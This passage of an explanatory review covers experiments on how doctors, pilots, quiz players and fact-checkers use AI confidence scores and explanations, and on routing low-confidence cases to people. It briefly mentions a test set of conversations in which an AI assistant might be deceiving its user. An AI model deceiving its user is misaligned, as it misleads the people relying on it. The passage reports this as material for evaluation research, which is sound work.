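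This is the main evidence that hedging can lower acceptance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Poelitz and colleagues say that Kim and colleagues found something similar, and that hedges in the medical experiment did not improve accuracy, but accuracy there rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. The two experiments are compatible. In the medical experiment, people could search for the answer when a hedge made them doubtful, so they could reject wrong answers and still confirm right ones. In the puzzle experiment, they could use only the conversation.

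### Confidence and explanations in a quiz tournament

Experienced people may also look past stated confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 different AI systems. On questions where they worked together, the players first agreed on an answer. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a numerical confidence score and a written explanation, and chose a final answer.

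The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always picked the right AI whenever at least one was right would have reached 77.6%, so the teams achieved complementarity. The confidence scores contributed little to this. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why players said they revised their answers. Players cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, explanations in 4.4% and confidence scores in 2.2%. Decisions based on the scores were right only 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the AI systems, so a score of 90% did not necessarily mean the same thing from one system as from another.

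Explanations were not a common reason either, but players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, an AI agreed with the players at 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer at 80%. The players switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the question's text.

Players also responded to features that were poor guides to accuracy. Quotations helped predict which explanation they would choose, but understanding of the question and coherent reasoning were better predictors of whether the answer was right. All these results are correlations, because the experimenters did not vary the scores or explanations to test their effects. For example, explanations with specific clues may have been more common on easier questions.

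### How accurate recent models' stated confidence is

A language model can hedge in the right places only if it can estimate its own accuracy well. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely their answers were to be right. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

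That average combines overconfidence on difficult logic questions with underconfidence on easier science and reading questions, a pattern that psychologists have also found in people. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death and stated how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years. On average, they stated 34% confidence that a guess was within one year, but the actual probability was about 10%. Models that developers market as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 percentage points on this test, compared with 15.0 for the other chat models.

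*ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026, includes newer models. Calibration error has generally fallen with recent releases of larger models, but a small model from the same period was badly calibrated.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 12.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 |
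| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 |
| GPT-5, standard setting | 76.6% | 6.7 |

*When Words Fall Short* (September 2026) used mathematics questions to measure both calibration and discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Discrimination was measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.58, GPT-5 mini 0.64 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.69, while a system the researchers had trained specifically to estimate confidence scored 0.88.

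*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. When it gave high confidence scores, they were close to its actual accuracy on clean material and slightly too high when the relevant evidence was buried.

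### What makes a hedge useful

In all these tests, researchers asked the models for a figure. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, instead counted the hedges that five open models wrote without being asked. In May 2026 they gave each model 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail. One incomplete question, "Of which tribe was this chief?", left out that the chief was Geronimo.

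The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. This is the right direction, because a hedge is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hedge})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{hedge})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{right})}$$

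In Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedges were equally common on right and wrong answers, so a hedge did not change the odds that an answer was wrong. In Sadi and colleagues' data, hedges were about 2.2 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and other answers 40% of the time.

However, hedges also have to appear on a large share of the wrong answers. At the rates in this study, 1,000 answers would include about 443 wrong ones, and the models would hedge about 171 answers in total. A person who checked only those 171 would find about 109 errors and miss the other 334. Checking 171 answers at random would find about 76 errors. The AUROC of the wording was only 0.56.

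The models did not hedge wrong answers significantly more often when the question lacked a key detail, even though they had to guess what it referred to. They asked for clarification on about a third of these questions and usually answered the rest as if nothing were missing. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, and the researchers had turned the models' reasoning down or off. But larger commercial models also rarely hedged in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 used general hedges in under 1% of cases. When they saw the puzzle as an image, they asked for clarification after 3.5%, 16.7% and 6.2% of instructions, respectively.

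Developers can train models to be better at choosing which answers to hedge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a method, LACIE, in which a simulated listener accepts or rejects each answer. Training rewards the model when the listener accepts a right answer, and penalises it when the listener accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. A model would therefore lose reward if it hedged every answer or none.

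## Experiments with doctors and pilots

Most participants in the experiments so far knew little about the task and had little at stake. Professionals can check an answer against their own training, which could help them use a confidence score better or lead them to ignore it. Experiments with pilots and doctors include examples of both, and of experts following wrong advice that looked confident.

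### An icing aid in the cockpit

Ice on the wings or tail of an aircraft can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. The two kinds of stall call for roughly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* tested computer aids for this problem with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had a display that gave commands for responding to it. Pilots with either aid handled the ice better than unaided pilots when the aid's information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate, especially if the display gave commands.

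McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots do better when they know how confident a decision aid is. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid based on a neural network. Half were told only how reliable the aid was overall. The others had a continually updated display of its current and past confidence.

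The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. Reversing matters most when the aid is wrong, because a pilot who has acted on its diagnosis has to notice the mistake and change the response.

Pilots have an advantage over most overseers because they can see fairly quickly whether the aircraft is recovering. A low score can help them without indicating the right answer if it makes them readier to change their minds. But both groups had the aid, so the experiment does not show whether the display removed the harm from wrong advice or only reduced it.

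Pilots may also not want to judge how far to trust a system. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, a preliminary study of tools for choosing where to divert a flight, pilots demanded a system that was guaranteed to be trustworthy and rejected the idea of working this out during an emergency.

### Skin lesions and a misleading AI

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) was a much larger experiment in medicine, using an image classifier that is old by current standards. It had 302 participants from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the rest were trainee dermatologists or general practitioners. The participants chose among seven diagnoses for photographs of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then with one kind of support.

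Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when participants saw the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses. A single probability that the lesion was malignant did not improve accuracy. A doctor who sees only this risk score, such as "84%", does not know which of the three malignant diagnoses the AI rated most likely. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the score may suit a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. Showing similar images with known diagnoses did not help either, and participants took about three and a half times as long to use them as to use the seven probabilities.

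Participants switched to the AI's first choice more often when the AI gave it a much higher probability than it gave their own diagnosis. When they kept a different diagnosis, it was usually one the AI had ranked second or third.

But the average participant with AI support did no better than the AI alone, which was right 77.7% of the time when each diagnosis counted equally, as in the experiment. Tschandl and colleagues found a clearer advantage when they combined the AI's probabilities with the judgments of many people. The combination was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 73.7% for groups of people without the AI and 76.9% for the AI alone on the same images.

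Beginners changed their diagnosis in 26.0% of cases and experts in 14.7%. Experts gained about 13 percentage points on cases where they were unsure and nothing on cases where they were confident. The researchers measured confidence indirectly, by how quickly people answered. They conclude that confident experts should ignore the AI or not consult it.

In a second experiment, with 155 participants, the researchers altered the AI's output on some images to mislead people. Where the AI had given the correct diagnosis the highest probability, they rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had that value instead. Nothing in the display marked these images as unusual. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the original probabilities and fell by 6.3 points with the misleading ones. The misleading probabilities reduced accuracy at every level of experience,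 including among people with more than ten years of practice.

### Chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. Although the latest version of the paper dates from August 2026, the AI is CheXpert, a research model from 2019 that gives the probability that each of several conditions is present. These probabilities are risk scores, so the AI is least certain when they are in the middle of the range.

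Radiologists read X-rays with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Beforehand, the radiologists learned how the AI performed and saw its output for fifty example patients. For each X-ray, they used a slider to give their own probability that a condition was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

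Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.85, and statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' would have raised that to 0.88.

When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their estimates came no closer to the specialists' opinion on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

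The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a probability below 20%, a confident prediction that it was absent, and less accurate when the probability was in the uncertain middle range. Too few X-rays had probabilities above 80% to say much about confident predictions that a condition was present. The AI also made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure, but less accurate when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

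### Why uncertain predictions did harm

Someone who combined the two sources correctly could not, on average, be made worse off by extra information. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model to X-rays that the same person had read both with and without the AI. If $q$ is the radiologist's own probability of disease and $s$ is the AI's prediction, the probability they report after seeing it is $p$, where

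$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=b\,\ln\frac{P(s\mid\text{disease})}{P(s\mid\text{no disease})}+d\,\operatorname{logit}(q)$$

The fraction measures how strongly the AI's prediction points towards disease. A person who combined the evidence correctly would have $b=d=1$ and would calculate the fraction after accounting for what they already knew from the X-ray.

The radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI too little weight, with $b$ at 0.26 and $d$ at 0.88. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. This second error is a general form of the correlation neglect described earlier.

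Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist thinks this patient has a 50% chance of it, and the AI gives 30%. The odds of disease implied by the AI's figure are almost four times the odds for a typical patient. A radiologist who treats that figure as separate evidence will therefore become more worried, and the fitted model puts their new estimate at about 59%. But if both estimates rest mainly on the same shadow in the image, the AI's lower figure is a reason for doubt, and the radiologist should have gone below 50% instead of above it.

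Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by what would happen if the radiologists made this mistake. The "correct combination" in the table comes from the researchers' statistical model.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent evidence | Share of assessments | Observed change in error, in points | Change with correct combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
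| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

Giving the AI too little weight limits the gains in the first row, but it cannot explain the harm, because someone who made only that mistake would still adjust their judgment in the right direction. Training that only encouraged radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire, because it would also make their adjustments in the wrong direction larger.

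These results look less favourable than those for skin lesions, probably partly because the two groups made different kinds of decisions. The dermatology participants chose one of seven diagnoses and could gain up to 14 points by adopting the AI's first choice. The radiologists adjusted a probability, and moved it only part of the way toward the AI's.

### One reader for each X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, either a radiologist or the AI should usually decide a case alone. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its prediction. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. Showing them the prediction also slowed them by about 4%.

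The researchers used the experimental data to calculate the best way to route cases to the AI, a radiologist or both. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm was half as bad as a missed condition. They then varied the dollar cost assigned to a miss. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI would decide almost every case alone if a miss cost less than $100. If a miss was very costly, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case, this routing would reduce the harm from errors and save about $4.90 per patient.

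The plan covers one condition at a time, whereas a radiologist normally checks an X-ray for many. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they did in the experiment. If they know they receive only the cases that were difficult for the AI, they may become more suspicious of every image. The calculation also depends on how well radiologists currently use the predictions, so training could change the answer. If they correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment, they would see its prediction in many more cases.

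### Recent studies of clinicians

Newer studies have shown clinicians the AI's confidence in several ways, but most are small. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 American clinicians whether ultrasound images of breast tissue showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. The clinicians judged ten images without the AI, ten with its answer, and ten in each of three later stages that also showed its probabilities. The AI was right 81% of the time.

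Low confidence scores made the clinicians trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer to diagnose. High scores made them trust it more, but Rezaeian and colleagues report that high scores also lowered their accuracy through over-reliance. This over-reliance finding is less convincing than the results for low scores. High and low scores appeared on different images, which may have differed in difficulty, and all participants went through the stages in the same order. An AI with 81% accuracy also makes only about two errors in ten images, too few to measure over-reliance well. Participants had to give their own diagnosis only if they disagreed with the AI, so agreeing was less work.

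The clearest benefit comes from a trial published in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and saw each recommendation rated with a number and a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

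The rating was the average of judgments by three other language models, not ChatGPT's own confidence. Other models can expose an error that the first model is certain about, provided they do not share it. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the rating together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment with laypeople, an overall accuracy figure did little by itself, which suggests that the rating mattered more. But half of the recommendations were wrong, so greater caution alone could have raised the scores, as with the hedged answers in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment.

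Other studies measured opinions and speed. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. Information about the AI's uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose even more among trainees. These would be good results if the physicians still caught the faulty outlines, which neither figure measures. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (2026) found that additional information did not significantly change physicians' confidence in their decisions or how effective they thought the AI was.

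Even a good confidence display may help least in the cases where doctors most need help. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) studied doctors who used AI to inspect Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The doctors tended to be unsure when wrong AI guidance led them to change a decision for the worse, and the AI's assessment was often unstable in those cases too. The study did not display probabilities. A low score could have warned the doctors against relying on the AI in such cases, but it would not have shown them what they were looking at.

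### Judging first, and an aid that stops working

Many designers try to prevent over-reliance by asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. They reason that a person who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it, and that someone who has already examined the case should be better able to notice a mistake. Psychologists call this approach a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people think the case through.

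*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a randomised trial with an AI that gradually failed. The AI output only "normal" or "abnormal", with no confidence display, so the trial examined whether doctors notice a failing aid and overrule it, not whether they use confidence scores well.

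The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds after learning that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed a picture of a different recording with each sound, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

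The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every answer the AI gave in the last block was wrong, so anyone who simply copied it would have scored zero there. Participants agreed with it 42% of the time.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. The recordings did not explain the lower score, because the first group's initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the trial, and its members had often been right before changing their minds.

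Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system began to doubt themselves. In the group that judged first, participants' confidence in their initial answers dropped before their trust in the AI did. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported noticing the decline.

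The paper proposes two possible standards for successful oversight. A person working with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. When the AI was good, these participants missed the first standard, scoring 81% with its help while the AI alone scored 90%. When the AI was bad, they missed the second, doing worse with its help than without it.

With 24 people in each group, the trial is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does show that an independent judgment is not enough protection. The dermatology experiment supports this, since its participants also gave a diagnosis before seeing the misleading probabilities. Schlicker and colleagues note that asking for a first judgment may still preserve diagnostic skill, although it takes time. Developers also need that judgment if they want to match a score to the person's own confidence,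 as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose.

Schlicker and colleagues recommend that AI systems give cues such as uncertainty indicators. These would have helped here only if the fault had also lowered the displayed confidence. A fault that leaves the scores high would look like the misleading AI in the dermatology experiment. The researchers therefore also want hospitals and developers to monitor performance across many patients, where a drop in accuracy is easier to see than in a single doctor's cases.

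### Experts compared with laypeople

Experts seem to resist wrong advice better than laypeople, but they also reject more good advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) measured both tendencies in dermatologists. They kept their first answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where it was right and the AI's was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where theirs was wrong and the AI's was right. With the AI's advice, they corrected 139 wrong answers and abandoned 82 right ones, a small net gain.

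The dermatologists followed both good and bad advice less often than laypeople in an earlier study, who sorted paintings into art periods. They also reported less trust in the AI. But the tasks and stakes were different, so expertise may not fully explain these results.

Comparing people with different levels of experience in the same profession is fairer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists saw no confidence scores.

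| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Experience did not affect the results of the heart-sound trial, and Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from it. Radiologists who judged their own accuracy more correctly gained more from the AI. This fits Li and Steyvers's model, in which a person needs to know their own accuracy to find the switch point.

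Doctors can also lose their advantage when a task doesn't let them use their knowledge. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment for an invented disease. Doctors thought the treatment worked better for the "highly sensitive" patients, although it worked equally well in both groups. They made the same mistake when the treatment did not work at all. An earlier study with laypeople had similar results.

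Not all clinicians over-rely on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found over-reliance or related biases described in 10 of 57 studies, while other studies reported that clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing an error. None of the experiments described here gave professionals and laypeople the same task with the same confidence scores, so it is still uncertain how expertise changes the way people use the scores.

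### Limits of simulated cases

Researchers choose cases that make effects easy to measure, which can change the size of those effects. Tschandl and colleagues showed participants equal numbers of images for each of seven diagnoses. AI support helped most with pigmented actinic keratoses and related early cancers (by 31.5 percentage points), but these made up only 3% of the collection the images came from, while ordinary moles made up 57%. A clinic with a mix of cases like that collection's might see a smaller average gain.

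As in the experiments with laypeople, the AI made errors far more often than a good product would. It was wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' later cases and half of the cases in the ChatGPT trial, so these experiments could understate how easily doctors would miss a rare error.

Simulated cases also lack some of the information, pressure and consequences of real ones. In the heart-sound trial, participants could not examine the patient or look up vital signs, either of which might have exposed the AI's mistakes. They also did not face the fatigue and competing demands of a hospital shift. The radiology experiment was more realistic, although no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Its participants used an interface like their usual one and were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays.

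In a small additional study that was closer to clinical practice, Tschandl and colleagues asked 11 doctors to reconsider lesions from patients they had previously seen in person, without telling them that they had seen these patients. When the doctors were shown the AI's probabilities, their rate of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%, and they changed their decision from removal to monitoring for 7 of 45 benign lesions. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

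Long-term use is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Schlicker and colleagues' AI went from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 recordings, but in practice a fault might be slight or intermittent and appear after months of reliable service. By then, doctors may trust the system more and have lost some of the skill needed to notice its errors.

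## Experiments in which the score decides what people review

An organisation can have people decide only the cases where the AI's confidence score falls below a threshold, instead of showing them the score on every case. This routing has produced gains in experiments, but most were small, and some systems did not improve.

### Choosing a threshold

An organisation can set a threshold in four steps:

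1. Collect past cases with known answers that the machine did not train on. For each one, record the machine's answer, its score and a person's answer.
2. For every possible threshold, work out how accurate the decisions would have been if the machine had settled the cases above it and people had decided the others.
3. Choose the most accurate threshold among those that send people no more cases than they have time to review.
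4. Measure the accuracy again on held-out data, meaning other past cases that played no part in the choice.

The last step is necessary because someone who tries a hundred thresholds will probably find one that looks good by luck.

If the machine gives a risk score, its uncertain cases are in the middle of the range, so a rule that sends those cases to people needs a lower and an upper threshold. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used such a rule to find animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. They chose thresholds that send people about 1% of the photographs. They estimate that a project collecting 109,000 photographs a month would then need at most about three hours of human work instead of 302.

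Routing affects only the cases that go to people. If these are a share $q$ of all cases, the overall accuracy is

$$A = A_m + q\,(h_q - m_q)$$

where $A_m$ is the machine's accuracy on all cases, $m_q$ is its accuracy on the routed cases, and $h_q$ is people's accuracy on those same cases. A worthwhile gain therefore has two conditions. The score must find the machine's errors, so that $m_q$ is low, and people must do better than the machine on the cases it finds. Their accuracy on all the other cases makes no difference.

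### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Both conditions held in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's chatbot had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained to search the web, select evidence and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so it could range from 50% to 100%. The scores were fairly well calibrated.

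The researchers also recruited 475 people online to check the sentences without AI help. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. When people decided every sentence with an AI score of 0.62 or less, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain over the AI alone.

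| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI's accuracy | Accuracy of people's majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The middle row is calculated from the other two. Both people and the AI were less accurate on the low-confidence sentences, but the AI's accuracy was 27 points below its average and people's was 9 points below theirs. People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on these sentences, which made up about 15% of the total. That gives an overall gain of 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences.

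Routing still left most of the AI's errors in place. The 280 routed sentences included about 111 of its 236 errors. The other 125 scored above the threshold, so no person would have checked them.

The gain also depended on having several people check each routed sentence. In a later round, individual raters without assistance were right on 67.3% of the routed sentences. With one such rater per sentence, routing would have added only about one point.

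The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, a limitation they acknowledge, so the true gain may be slightly smaller than 1.6 points. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone, so the improvement does not depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

### What to show the reviewers

The AI's verdict was wrong on about 40% of the routed sentences, so showing it to reviewers could easily mislead them. *Human-AI Complementarity* tested nine displays against no assistance, each with a separate group of about 72 people. The displays showed different parts of the AI's work: its search results, the passages it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence score.

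| What reviewers saw | Accuracy on all routed sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure in each row is calculated from the others. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right, but lost most of that advantage when it was wrong. Evidence without a verdict was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because an accurate quotation can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

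Search results alone made almost no difference, and neither did a display of one argument for the sentence's accuracy and one against it.

Showing people the AI's verdict with its confidence score led them to over-rely on the AI. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than without assistance. People who saw only the verdict also did worse, but not significantly, so the experiment does not show that adding the score made the verdict more misleading.

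Routing sent reviewers only sentences with scores between 50% and 62%, though, so showing the score could hardly help them decide which of these verdicts to doubt. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts over-relied on the AI even when the researchers offered to double their pay if they were at least 80% accurate.

The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and evidence. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. That is two percentage points higher than routing to people without assistance, but the comparison used ratings from the first round. People from earlier rounds could take part again, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement.

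A third round used practised raters for the comparison. Without assistance, individual raters were 82.7% accurate on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round.

| What practised reviewers saw | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Full output, including verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Showing evidence now gave almost no advantage. It may have helped only inexperienced raters, or the earlier result may have been partly luck, since it was the only significant improvement among nine comparisons (p = .023). Showing the full output now significantly lowered individual accuracy on the routed sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%, and overall accuracy was 1.4 points lower than with no assistance.

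Showing evidence without a verdict is therefore the safer design, although all the displays slowed people down and search results alone slowed them the most.

### Telling reviewers that the machine deferred

Many estimates of routing, like Agarwal and colleagues' plan for chest X-rays, assume that people would give the same answers whether or not they knew that the AI had deferred a case to them. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 198 people and 80 photographs that their model had deferred. Each photograph came with a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, both, or neither.

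People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw neither the notice nor the prediction, and 61.9% when they saw only the notice. The researchers suspect that the notice made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

Showing people the prediction did harm because they and the model tended to get the same photographs wrong. Without seeing the prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong. They already agreed with many of its right answers, so its wrong answers differed from theirs more often and could change their minds more often.

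A similar notice had a drawback in medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have more than one. For one group, the researchers hid the AI's wrong ratings and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

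| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's wrong ratings | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong ratings prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed significantly more treatments than they did without AI. Their overall accuracy was also lower, though not significantly.

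Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a missing rating as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They could still see the AI's ratings for the other conditions, which may have drawn their attention to those. In the wildlife experiment, people answered only one question about each photograph, so a deferral could not shift their attention to a different question in this way.

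The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue could have contributed to the difference. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to decide which ratings to hide. A real confidence score would miss some wrong ratings and hide more right ones.

### A wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gain than the DeepMind study. It used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that is not a frontier system now. The 1,586 questions came from eight sources and included web research, long stories, expert-level science, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user.

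The human answers came from 420 people, with at least three people answering each question. Xu and colleagues used 40% of the questions to calibrate the scores and choose thresholds, then tested them on the other 952. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of these, and the majority answer from people was right on 49.9%. Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more right answers than the model alone. The study was far too small to tell a gain of this size from chance.

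On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the AI was wrong. A rule that sent exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy to about 78%, so routing achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

Xu and colleagues partly blame the confidence score, which they say was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. In their detailed results, though, the best version of the score separated right from wrong answers fairly well on 191 questions from all eight sources (AUROC 0.81). On the 306 conversations that might involve deception, every version performed about as well as chance (AUROC close to 0.50). In one set of these conversations, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence stayed high.

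The second condition for a gain was also not met. On the 122 test questions in the AI's least confident group, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 35.2% of the time. Sending all of these questions to people would have slightly lowered accuracy, even though the low confidence scores were correct signs that the questions were difficult.

### Why the two studies differ

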